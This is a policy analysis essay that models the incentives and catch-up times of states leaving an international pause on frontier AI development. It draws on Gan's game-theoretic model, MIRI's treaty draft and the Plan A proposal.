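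Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sceptical. Military strength may depend mainly on having many important weapons such as drones, and AI may not let a country manufacture them fast enough because robotics has advanced slowly. Armed forces also need time to adopt what AI makes possible. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* calls the present American lead of a few months effectively meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to turn such technology into an advantage. Nuclear weapons also let a technologically weaker state resist a stronger one, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast. However, Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large enough AI lead could let one power disarm its rivals.

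Delays in factories and armies would change Gan's result a good deal. If a leader needed two years after its breakout to equip its forces, the others would have those two years on top of the 3.9 months, and the growth of compute during the pause would matter much less. The formula is most relevant for advantages that need little equipment, such as cyberattacks, or if AI becomes able to speed up manufacturing. If no lead is ever decisive, a departing leader gains better products, better science and perhaps a temporary military edge, which it would have to weigh against sanctions and a renewed race.

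### Would a leader be content with a freeze?

A freeze should be worth more to whoever is in front, and Gan's game illustrates how much this could matter. Each country values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at another 4. While both pause, each keeps its share of control, χ, faces a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and loses 0.2 from its payoff. If one country breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets all the control, but its risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and it loses 0.8.

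Staying: 0.9 × (1 + 4χ) − 0.2

Breaking out: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

Gan's main example gives each country half of the control, so staying is worth 2.5 to both. If the leader has 60 percent, staying is worth 2.86 to it and 2.14 to the laggard. A successful breakout would therefore gain the laggard about three times as much as the leader. By Gan's formulas, a leader with more than about 69 percent of the control would rather stay even if a breakout were certain to succeed. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the 69 percent figure depends on guesses, but in this game the advantage of staying always grows with rank.

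This holds only if the pause preserves the countries' ranking. Gan assumes it does, because both countries stop adopting new ideas as well as doing their own research. A real agreement might not. *AI breakout time*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, notes that a freeze could hold each company at its current level or let the others catch up to the leader's level and go no further. Both main proposals are closer to letting others catch up, since MIRI's training cap is the same for all parties and Plan A makes research public. After some years, the leader would share first place with at least one rival, though it would still have more chips and, under the MIRI draft, its older models from above the cap. A government that cared about being ahead might come to see such an agreement as a gradual loss of its lead.

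The leader also has to take the first risks. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in use from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. Only a state moving past the frontier faces the second danger at an untried level. In Gan's model, the full run carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the second half of the index accounts for three quarters of the cumulative hazard. For a run that starts with the pause, the stretch up to 0.29 on the index carries about a 15 percent chance. If a lead at that level were decisive, the leader could secure its advantage and stop before the most dangerous part of the run. Gan also considers a 25 percent risk for the full run, which would reduce the risk of the first stretch to about 3 percent.

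A loss of control would hurt both the leader and the laggard, but the leader has less reason to risk it. In the game by Roussel and colleagues, two equal rivals are in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty about the technology. Each pauses if the other does, provided it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. As one pulls ahead, this threshold falls for the leader, because racing can add less to its chance of winning, and rises for the laggard. Once the leader has about an 81 percent chance of winning, its threshold reaches zero, and it prefers to pause however little it fears a catastrophe.

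This leader is content with a mutual pause because it expects to win anyway. Roussel and colleagues model a game played only once, so their leader never has to worry that the other side will narrow its lead during the pause. In a halt that might last decades, a leader would need another reason to be content, and the obvious one is fear of what it might build.

That fear may not be strong in Washington. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Concern has since grown inside the industry. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. But these employees do not decide whether their country stays in a treaty. A leading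 state that dismissed the danger of superintelligence could still fear preventive sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to use against any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance.

Finally, a leader might stay because it can always leave later. In Gan's model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed from the start, 27 percent if they first pause for a year to do safety research, and 7 percent if they pause for two years. A leader that intended to win eventually would therefore do much better to pause for two years first. This gain depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach 1 on the index also ends the danger from the other's programme, for example with a defensive intervention. If the other programme instead runs to its end, the risk after a two-year pause is 79 percent.

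The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about a unilateral US pause. It estimates that the US lead is 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so Washington could slow down for a while and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Under a treaty, China would pause too, which should give the United States more time.

But the laggard also accumulates compute during a shared pause. The follower in the earlier example is six months behind and has half the leader's compute. If both restart on the same day after two years, the leader finishes its run in 6.5 months and the follower in 9.7. The leader then has a little over 3 months to use its advantage, instead of the 6 it would have had without the pause. The capability gap when the leader finishes is as wide as before, so a leader that needs only brief superiority loses little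 by waiting. One that needs time to build weapons or persuade others to submit loses about half the time it would have had. A leader that also expected its capability lead to shrink would have another reason to leave early.

An agreement could also include terms designed to make leaving later less rewarding. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes as placing or building large data centres so that the other side could disable or destroy them if the deal collapsed. By Gan's formula, restoring the leader's 12-month window after a two-year pause would require destroying fifteen sixteenths of the leader's compute. A leader that stayed only because it could leave later would have good reason to refuse such a term.

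## How fast a lagging state could reach the permitted frontier

A laggard that leaves an agreement can copy much of what the leader had to discover, but it may still need longer to catch up than the leader's head start suggests. Its catch-up time, the number of months it needs to reach a fixed permitted frontier, depends on how much of its progress comes from its own research and how much from the leader. Gan's model separates these two sources for a follower that secretly resumes development while a leader six months ahead stays paused.

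### The catch-up law

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, to its capability each month. Diffusion, the progress it makes by absorbing what the leader has already worked out, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. While the leader stands still, a gap of *g* therefore shrinks at a speed of

*a* + δ*g*

To find when it reaches zero, add the constant *a*/δ to the gap. The sum shrinks at δ times its own size, so it decays exponentially. If the gap was G when the leader halted, then after *t* months

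*g* + *a*/δ = (G + *a*/δ) e^{−δt}

The follower catches up when *g* is zero, which happens when e^{δt} equals 1 + δG/*a*. Solving for *t* gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/*a*

The ratio u is the progress the follower is gaining from the leader when the halt begins, divided by the progress it is gaining from its own research. If u is 4, the follower is gaining four times as much from the leader.

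Gan takes a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 from the AI Futures Project's estimates for China. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was G/(*a* + δG), and dividing the catch-up time by this gives

T*/lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

The catch-up time is twice the lag when u is about 3.9, which makes δ about 0.13. Diffusion then supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start. The table uses these values.

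| Months since the leader halted | Share of the original gap left | Closed per month by own research | Closed per month by diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 59% | 3.4% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 31% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 13% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |

At its starting speed, the follower would close the six-month gap in six months. But it slows as the gap narrows, because it has less left to learn from the leader, and by the end it is moving at a fifth of its original speed. It closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would not slow down, and would close the same gap in six months.

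The share of progress that comes from diffusion is inferred from the catch-up time and the lag, and it changes a lot when they do. With a 12-month catch-up time, a lag of 4 months implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of initial progress, and a lag of 8 months implies 58 percent. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. His argument fits the formula but is not an independent check on it, because his group also supplied the inputs.

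### How a pause shortens the catch-up

The fuller version of the model lets research speed up as compute grows and as better AI helps with the work. Gan fits it to the same 6 and 12 months, which gives a δ of 0.106 and a diffusion share of 81 percent. Both countries obey the pause but keep adding chips until the follower breaks out. If it broke out at the start of the pause, it would need 12.0 months to reach the frontier. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the gap between the two countries has not changed.

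This happens because the follower's own research doubles each year as its compute quadruples. Diffusion is not the cause, since it depends only on the gap. Using two and four times the original *a* in the simple formula gives 8.2 and 5.1 months, close to the full model's results. When Gan doubled the leader's full-speed run from 18 to 36 months, the time the follower needed after two years of pause barely changed, at 5.8 months.

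The growth of the follower's compute matters much more. If its stock grew by a factor of 2.2 each year, Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, the simple formula would give a catch-up time of 9.7 months after one year and 7.7 months after two. If the agreement stopped the follower from adding chips, as the Executive Council in MIRI's draft could, the catch-up time would not fall.

The 12-month starting point also assumes that the follower does very little research of its own. Gan notes that the follower does research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. That seems low for a serious rival, and a follower with the same six-month lag that did more research would catch up much sooner. In the table, the diffusion shares and months are Gan's, and the first column converts his research speeds into compute.

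| Compute that would match the follower's own research, as a share of the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch up at the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% (main case) | 81% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

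The countries in the first and last rows are equally far behind, but after a two-year pause one needs almost five times as long as the other to reach the permitted frontier. An inspector who knew only the size of the gap could not tell which would get there sooner. A close rival's chips and research staff are better evidence of how soon it could catch up.

The other parties can lengthen the catch-up by restricting either source of progress. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what tighter chip controls might do, lengthens it from 12 months to 13.3. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. An embargo on new chips comes rather late against a close rival that leaves openly, because the rival already owns most of the chips it would use in a one-year sprint. Cutting off its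 access to the leader's models and methods would slow it more.

### A state much further behind

Gan models only a close rival. The simple formula can be tested on a state with a gap four times as wide, or about two years at the speed the leader was moving. With the same *a* and δ, u rises from 3.9 to 15.7, but the catch-up time rises only from 12 months to about 21. The far laggard needs 9 months to reach the close rival's starting point and 12 more to catch up. Doubling the gap again would add about 5 months. By this formula, a state with a gap a hundred times the close rival's would catch up in less than four years, which is implausible for a country with hardly any AI industry.

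The formula unrealistically lets the laggard absorb the same share of any gap, however wide. With a gap four times as wide, it would at first move more than three times as fast as the leader was moving before the halt. A country that could do that would not have been two years behind. If it was only keeping pace, as the close rival was, its δ must be much lower. The table compares these assumptions. In it, a laggard with a hundredth of the close rival's compute does a tenth as much research of its own, because in Gan's model research speed grows with the square root of compute.

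| Assumption about the far laggard | Own research, relative to the close rival | Share of the gap absorbed each month | Months to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researches and absorbs as well as the close rival | Same | 13% | 21 |
| Absorbs as well, but has far fewer chips | One tenth | 13% | 38 |
| Was only keeping pace | Same | 3.3% | 48 |
| Was only keeping pace, and has far fewer chips | One tenth | 4.1% | 95 |

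Scher and colleagues guess that the developer behind China's best company would need a couple of years, which is at the fast end of this range. Four to eight years seems more realistic for a country with few chips and few experienced engineers, and longer if it was still falling behind when the leader stopped.

Copying also takes chips and skilled engineers, who have to understand a method, reproduce it and fix what goes wrong. Much of what they need to know never appears in a paper. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. If chips are scarce for companies of that size, they would be far scarcer for a smaller country.

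Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team that reviewed past advances in AI methods and ran small tests of its own. The team found that the largest advances did not simply scale up from small versions, and that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate them. A state with few chips would therefore struggle to discover such methods, and would find it easier to adopt one that the leader had already proved at scale.

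How much chips matter also depends on where the agreement puts the frontier. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the cap in MIRI's draft in about twelve days. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, so almost any government could afford a single run, though it would need more chips for experiments. It would lack good training data and people who know how to use it. In Plan A, the frontier depends on years of added hardware, and a poor country that left the agreement could not afford enough to reach it.

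### The falling cost of a known capability

A laggard also gains because matching the abilities of existing models takes less compute over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that the usual estimate, that the compute needed falls threefold each year, rests on data from 2012 to 2023 and mostly covers pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

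The MIRI analysis instead uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a score that combines several benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The headline estimate, a weighted average of the slopes, is that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about 60 a year. The median slope gives a factor of 16. For the following year, the author forecast a factor of about 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

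If the compute needed to reach the frontier falls threefold a year, a laggard with a tenth of the compute the leader used would wait about 25 months until its chips were enough. If it falls 20-fold a year, the wait would be 9 months. With a hundredth of the compute, the waits would be 50 and 18 months. Faster progress would also undermine MIRI's treaty draft. At the 20-fold rate, an ability that needed a run at the prohibited threshold on signing day would, after 18 months, need only a week's unreported work on 16 chips. At the threefold rate, reaching that point would take more than four years.

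The higher figures are probably overestimates. Developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models look more capable than they are. Newer models also do more reasoning while answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use. In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, one objection was that a few unusual models drive the result. The author replied that levels without those models also show falls of 16 to 26 times a year. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who debated the estimate there, agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

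Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. A laggard would then need the data as well as the published method, and a cheap way to get good data is to generate it with the leader's model.

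These rates all come from a period without an agreement. Between 2023 and 2025, companies did research freely and released stronger models every few months, which followers could learn from. If the leader stopped and the treaty restricted research, the fall would presumably slow, though a state that had left would no longer be bound by the restrictions.

### Copying the leader's models

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires access to the leader's model but not to the model's weights or the leader's staff. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The Observatory found that the military was buying models that Chinese developers had distilled from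 American ones or trained on American compute. The documents do not show how much distillation contributes to China's overall progress.

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and argues for export controls, so it has an interest in stressing both points. Diffusion from the leading laboratories could explain much of how Chinese laboratories stay close with far less compute, but so could more efficient use of their chips.

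Distillation can bring a follower close to its teacher but helps little beyond that, which is one reason diffusion would fade as the gap closes. It also stops working when the leader keeps its best model private. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), given to a US congressional commission on China, Lohn observed that outsiders could not try Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills, so China would have to steal it to find out what it can do. He thinks the motive for theft is growing, because the best models now give a tactical advantage in cyberattacks and their developers hold thousands of undisclosed software flaws.

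Lohn lists model weights, algorithms, chips and the unwritten knowledge of how to train as possible targets of theft. A theft of weights does not fit the catch-up law, in which a fixed share of the gap closes each month. Stolen weights would immediately give the laggard an AI at the permitted frontier, if it had enough chips to run it, but would teach it much less about how to build the next one. That could be enough for a state that only wants to reach the frontier and not pass it, and such a state might not have to leave the agreement first.

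### A hidden project under Plan A

A state that obeyed Plan A could catch up legally. The plan makes research public, and Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the approved AIs would be available to everyone in the world. A government would cheat to have such an AI, or a better one, that no inspector could watch.

In *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) and the discussion beneath it, the AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and American enforcement was competent, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them later. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions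 to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team wrote that a secret project of this kind would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team gives the project about a 10 percent chance of reaching AI at the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that the deal will have collapsed or badly weakened by then.

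Gan's equations give a similar result. With a thirtieth of the leader's compute, research runs at about 18 percent of the leader's speed. If the hidden stock never grew and nothing leaked from elsewhere, a run that takes the leader 18 months would take the project about 14 years, or about 10 if it used all its compute for research rather than half. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a state with 1.5 percent of the world's compute hidden away would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But if the hidden stock doubled every six months, the leader's 18-month run would take the project about three and a half years. Inspectors would therefore have to keep newly made chips out of the project for the whole decade.

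Plan A's reliance on added hardware is a second defence because, the group argues, algorithms spread to a hidden project while compute does not. If algorithms kept improving freely and the hidden project could copy them, it could overcome a thirtyfold shortage of compute and train what the leading laboratories could train before the deal. This would take about three years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 14 months at MIRI's rate of 20 times a year. That is a drawback of a possible variant of Plan A that would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms. The group still thinks the variant is worth working out, because it would be easier to enforce and would leave less spare compute for a race if the deal collapsed.

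One reader asked what would stop a hidden project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. Another estimated that the human brain needs about one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) per second, so a hidden project with 1.5 million H100s would have the compute of more than a million brains and could reach superintelligence with a brain-like design. A member of the team replied that sudden advances that work with far less than frontier compute are rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This suggests the risk is low in any one year, but Plan A has to hold for more than ten years.

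The estimate also depends on when the deal starts. In the scenario, the deal takes effect about a year before AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the group calls hidden projects much more worrying if the deal starts after that point, because the cheats would begin with AI that can speed up their research. According to the post, many on the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain.

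Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the group's own assessment, many of the verification systems the plan needs do not exist yet. If inspectors missed ten times as many chips as the group expects, the 14-year run would shrink to about four and a half years.

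## Whether a lagging state's exit could be decisive

A laggard that catches up matches the AI the leader already has. If it keeps going, it passes the permitted frontier and has the world's best AI for as long as the other parties stay paused. It might use this temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage, such as a military victory. Or it might reach the most powerful AI before anyone else, which in Gan's model means finishing the capability index first. A laggard could pass the frontier without doing either.

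### Overtaking the leader and still losing

In Gan's example, two countries agree to pause for 36 months while both keep adding chips. The follower, six months behind, secretly resumes development on the first day. It catches up after 12 months and moves ahead. The leader waits out the whole pause, then restarts and still finishes first, at month 39.6.

The follower loses because once it is ahead, it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research, which runs at 0.131 times the leader's pace at the same capability and date. By Gan's equations, the follower is 0.06 ahead on the capability index after two years, about as far as it was behind when it left, and 0.21 ahead when the leader restarts. By then the leader has 64 times as much compute as at the start. The leader overtakes the follower in less than two months and finishes less than two months after that. If the leader had not restarted,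 the follower would have finished in month 48.

Gan points out that this breakout is not decisive if only arriving first counts. The bargaining game in the same paper still treats it as a loss for the leader, on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The model of research progress does not show that a temporary lead has such value.

The month 39.6 result also depends on how little research Gan's follower does. The table tracks the five rivals from the catch-up comparison, each six months behind, to the end of the race. The finishing and restart dates follow from Gan's equations but don't appear in the paper.

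| Compute that would match the follower's own research, as a share of the leader's | Month in which the follower finishes if the leader stays paused | Latest month in which the leader can restart and still finish first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% (main case) | 48 | 46 |
| 7% | 37 | 32 |
| 18% | 31 | 24 |
| 50% | 24 | 13 |
| 100% | 20 | 4 |

A leader that waits until month 36 beats only the weakest of these followers, and loses once the follower's own research matches about 5 percent of the leader's compute. A close rival could therefore win the whole race if the leader did nothing for long enough, which is a little over a year for a rival with half the leader's compute.

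These dates are probably too favorable to the follower. They assume that its compute doubles every six months after it breaks out, and that a leader that falls behind learns nothing from the state in front. Gan's diffusion runs only from leader to follower, but a former leader with good spies and engineers could presumably copy too. If the other states cut off the follower's chips and its stock stopped growing on the day it left, it would need about 20 years to finish in the main case, and a little over four if it had half the leader's compute.

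### What would let the laggard finish first

As the table shows, the simplest way for a laggard to win is for the leader not to restart. The leader might fail to notice the breakout, or might decide that a race is worse than falling behind. In Gan's scenario, an early race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than restart, until about six months of safety research have reduced the risk. By waiting six months, the leader loses the race only if the follower has nearly as much compute.

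A government that knows what is happening seems unlikely to refuse for longer unless it believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. In that case, it would probably try to stop the other project by force instead of competing with it.

The leader might also be unable to restart because it has dismantled its compute. Scher and colleagues considered this option for their treaty. They estimate that if the parties decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what superintelligence would require. Their treaty instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

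A leader could keep its advantage after destroying part of its compute. By Gan's equations, a leader that restarted at month 36 could have destroyed about 94 percent of its compute and still beat the main-case follower, as long as the remaining stock kept growing at the old rate. But if the rival had half as much compute as the leader, destroying half of the leader's stock would remove its advantage.

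If every party dismantled its chips, the laggard would face the same decade of rebuilding. The danger would come from a state that had kept some back. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres.

Scher and colleagues suggest, as an optional measure, that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. This creates a related risk that China could disable American chips as it left the agreement, though it would have to expect the United States to do the same to Chinese chips.

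A laggard might instead discover a method that needs much less compute, and keep it secret. Suppose Gan's follower made such a discovery on the day it caught up with the leader. If the leader waited until month 36 to restart, the follower could finish first with a method that made its chips about three times as productive in research. If the leader restarted on the day it fell behind, the method would have to make the follower's chips nearly 60 times as productive. A breakthrough as large as the transformer, which cut the compute needed about sevenfold, would therefore let the follower win only if the leader was also slow to respond.

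Estimates of how fast such savings accumulate vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds yearly reductions of between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but describes its method as quite unreliable. Most of these gains spread through the industry, so the leader shares in them. There is much less evidence about how often a laggard makes an advance that no one else has, which is the case that matters here.

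A shortage of chips would not rule out a decisive exit by a lagging state. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses a catalogue of past innovations to estimate how many would have been possible under various caps on compute. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

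A lagging state might discover a better algorithm but lack the compute to benefit much from it. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), algorithmic progress has so far favoured large training runs. In an extreme version of this pattern, a better algorithm raises capability only if its owner has enough compute to use it. In that case, once the leader found out how the laggard's method worked, it would gain more from the discovery than the laggard did.

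Stealing the leader's model would save a lagging state little time, even though a model is fairly easy to copy once a thief has access. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, and notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few. By Gan's equations, a follower that stole the leader's model on the first day of the pause would skip the 12 months of catching up but finish only about one month earlier, at month 47, because compute grows so quickly that a year of research at the start contributes little.

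Barnett worries particularly about models that can automate AI research, since their owner could improve algorithms quickly just by running them. The frozen model in Gan's scenario already automates machine learning engineering, so the one-month figure includes some of this speedup. The thief would still need research of its own to get ahead of the state it stole from.

### Using a lead before anyone finishes

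Gan's follower has the best AI in the world for almost 26 months, from month 12 until the leader passes it shortly before month 38. Whether it could do anything lasting with that time depends on how large a lead it needs. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, or 0.29 on the index, the follower falls short, since it has reached only 0.21 when the leader restarts. If six months of such progress were enough, it would have a decisive lead around month 28, nine or ten months before the leader passed it.

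The follower would also have to use its lead without revealing that it had left the agreement. If it attacked the leader's networks, or if its weapons suddenly improved, the leader would know that the pause was over.

AI at or below the permitted frontier could in principle be decisive too, but the leader already has such AI and has had more time to use it. A laggard would gain an advantage only by using its AI in ways the leader had ruled out for itself. Scher and colleagues expect AI to make some attacks much cheaper than the defence against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. They also expect a period in which AI can attack critical computer systems that nobody has yet secured. A laggard could do terrible damage in either way, but it would be no more likely to win, because the leader would still have its armed forces and every reason to restart AI development.

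### States with few chips

Most countries are far weaker than any follower in the table. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, uses this to answer the common objection that countries outside a halt would keep developing AI and overtake those inside. The team replies that a coalition can work without every country as long as its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing.

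If the United States, China and their close allies were all members, the team thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI chips. The outsider would need TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. The chips it already owned would wear out or become obsolete. It could not rent the coalition's chips for a forbidden project, because inspectors would check how those chips were used. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work for such a project abroad, and could arrest those who did. If a project went ahead anyway, the coalition would start with sanctions and could then launch cyberattacks and seize or disable hardware.

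The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that states outside the coalition could keep working on chips and algorithms. This would reduce the size of the cluster they needed and, in the extreme case, could cancel the coalition's advantage in compute. The team thinks a state with few chips would need many years to get that far.

How long a lagging state would have to wait depends on how fast compute needs fall, which is disputed. A state with a thousandth of the compute it needs would wait a little over six years if needs fell 3-fold a year, three years at 10-fold, and about 20 months at 60-fold. An isolated state would probably progress more slowly, because these rates come from rich companies that learn from one another. But a new method published anywhere could help it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that automating AI research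 could make compute needs fall faster.

"Many years" is therefore a reasonable guess, but MIRI wants a halt that might last for decades. Lowering the thresholds as methods improved would require monitoring ever smaller clusters. Barnett writes that if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling compute.

The argument is much weaker for a close rival's exit. It depends on the countries with the most chips being in the coalition, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls their membership vital. If China left, it would take its chips, researchers and chip industry with it, and the coalition could no longer count on Chinese help against anyone else. The draft requires a departing state to hand over or disable its AI chips and chip-making equipment during its notice period, but a state leaving in order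 to race would have little reason to comply.

### What a laggard might want short of victory

Few laggards could expect to win, so a government that left would probably have a smaller goal. It might want parity, meaning AI as good as the leader's and free of foreign inspectors. This would appeal most to a close rival that resented the leader's older models, which exceed the MIRI cap. But a state seeking parity would act like one seeking victory until it stopped, so other states would have to decide how to respond before they knew which goal it had.

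A lagging state might leave to gain markets for its AI companies. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside, because they would not pay the costs of compliance, and that one of them might build a better model than any member could offer. The team proposes that members ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. If the United States and China both enforced such a ban, a country that left alone would lose its richest customers. The commercial reason to leave would be stronger if several countries left together, or if the agreement had few members from the start.

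Threatening to leave could also gain a state more than leaving. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants to attract members by offering access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help and a smaller share of the monitoring costs. A government that hinted at withdrawal could ask for better terms on each. Scher and colleagues concede that a state that had left could still try to negotiate its way out of the coalition's countermeasures, so exit might open a new round of bargaining, as it did for North Korea.

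Even a country with no AI industry has bargaining power, because it can offer researchers a place to work. Only a small number of people can advance frontier AI, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that if even a few of them moved outside the agreement, the projects there would benefit out of proportion to the number who moved. A member might also secretly move its own research to such a country. A small state's exit could therefore matter because of the researchers or governments that used its territory.

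The leader can weaken some of these motives by sharing the benefits of its AI. In the game by Roussel and colleagues, the loser of a race that ends safely may still benefit from the winner's AI. The more the loser benefits, the less either side fears losing, and the easier it is to sustain a mutual pause. A laggard that wanted prestige or independence would be harder to satisfy.

### Harm without a lead

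An exit can be dangerous even if the state that leaves never gets ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists loss of control, misuse and war between great powers among the main risks of advanced AI. None of these requires the state responsible to be ahead.

Gan estimates how much of the danger could come from a follower. In one scenario without an agreement, the follower races while the leader slows down, putting 5 percent of its compute into making AI more capable and 25 percent into safety. The leader stays ahead throughout. The chance of a global catastrophe is 41 percent, and the follower's programme accounts for 31 of those percentage points. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the follower's programme stayed dangerous after the leader finished, the chance of catastrophe would be 86 percent.

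These numbers apply to a close rival. In Gan's model, a follower adds no risk of catastrophe until its AI can automate machine learning engineering, so a far laggard would add none for years. Misuse could start sooner, because a state or terrorist group may be able to do harm with AI that is far from able to escape human control. A departing state could also publish its model's weights. If the model was dangerous and small enough to run on a few chips, no government could reliably stop people from using it, and Barnett classifies such a release as almost impossible to reverse.

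The MIRI draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a project that is heading for superintelligence. If a lagging state had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centres could start a war over a project that might never have succeeded.

A laggard's exit could also give the leader a reason to leave. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that some members might abandon the limits and race as well if they learned of a forbidden project and were not sure they could stop it. In Gan's model, a 36-month pause that both countries keep cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 2.3 percent. If the leader left because a weak laggard had, it would bring back much of that risk, even though it would probably have beaten the laggard without leaving.

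To avoid that mistake, the leader would need to know how much research the other state could do by itself. Against the main-case follower in the table, it could spend more than three years on pressure and negotiation before restarting. Against a follower with half its compute, it would have 13 months. A leader that already wanted to leave the agreement would have little interest in finding out which kind of follower it faced.

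## How detection and response change each side's temptation

A state that secretly resumes development is betting that the others will find out too late or do nothing about it. Inspections can improve the chance of finding out in time, but the other side must also be willing to restart its own development in response. Gan models both conditions in a game between a leader and a follower, and calculates how much inspection an agreement needs and how much the two countries would pay for.

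### The four outcomes

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. When only one advances, inspectors may discover this in time, and the other country chooses whether to restart or keep waiting.

The payoffs below are for a country that holds half of the strategic control, and they exclude the cost of monitoring. They use the values from Gan's earlier example, where survival is worth 1 and complete control is worth another 4.

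| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It breaks out and the other country never responds | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other country advances | 20% | 0.6 |

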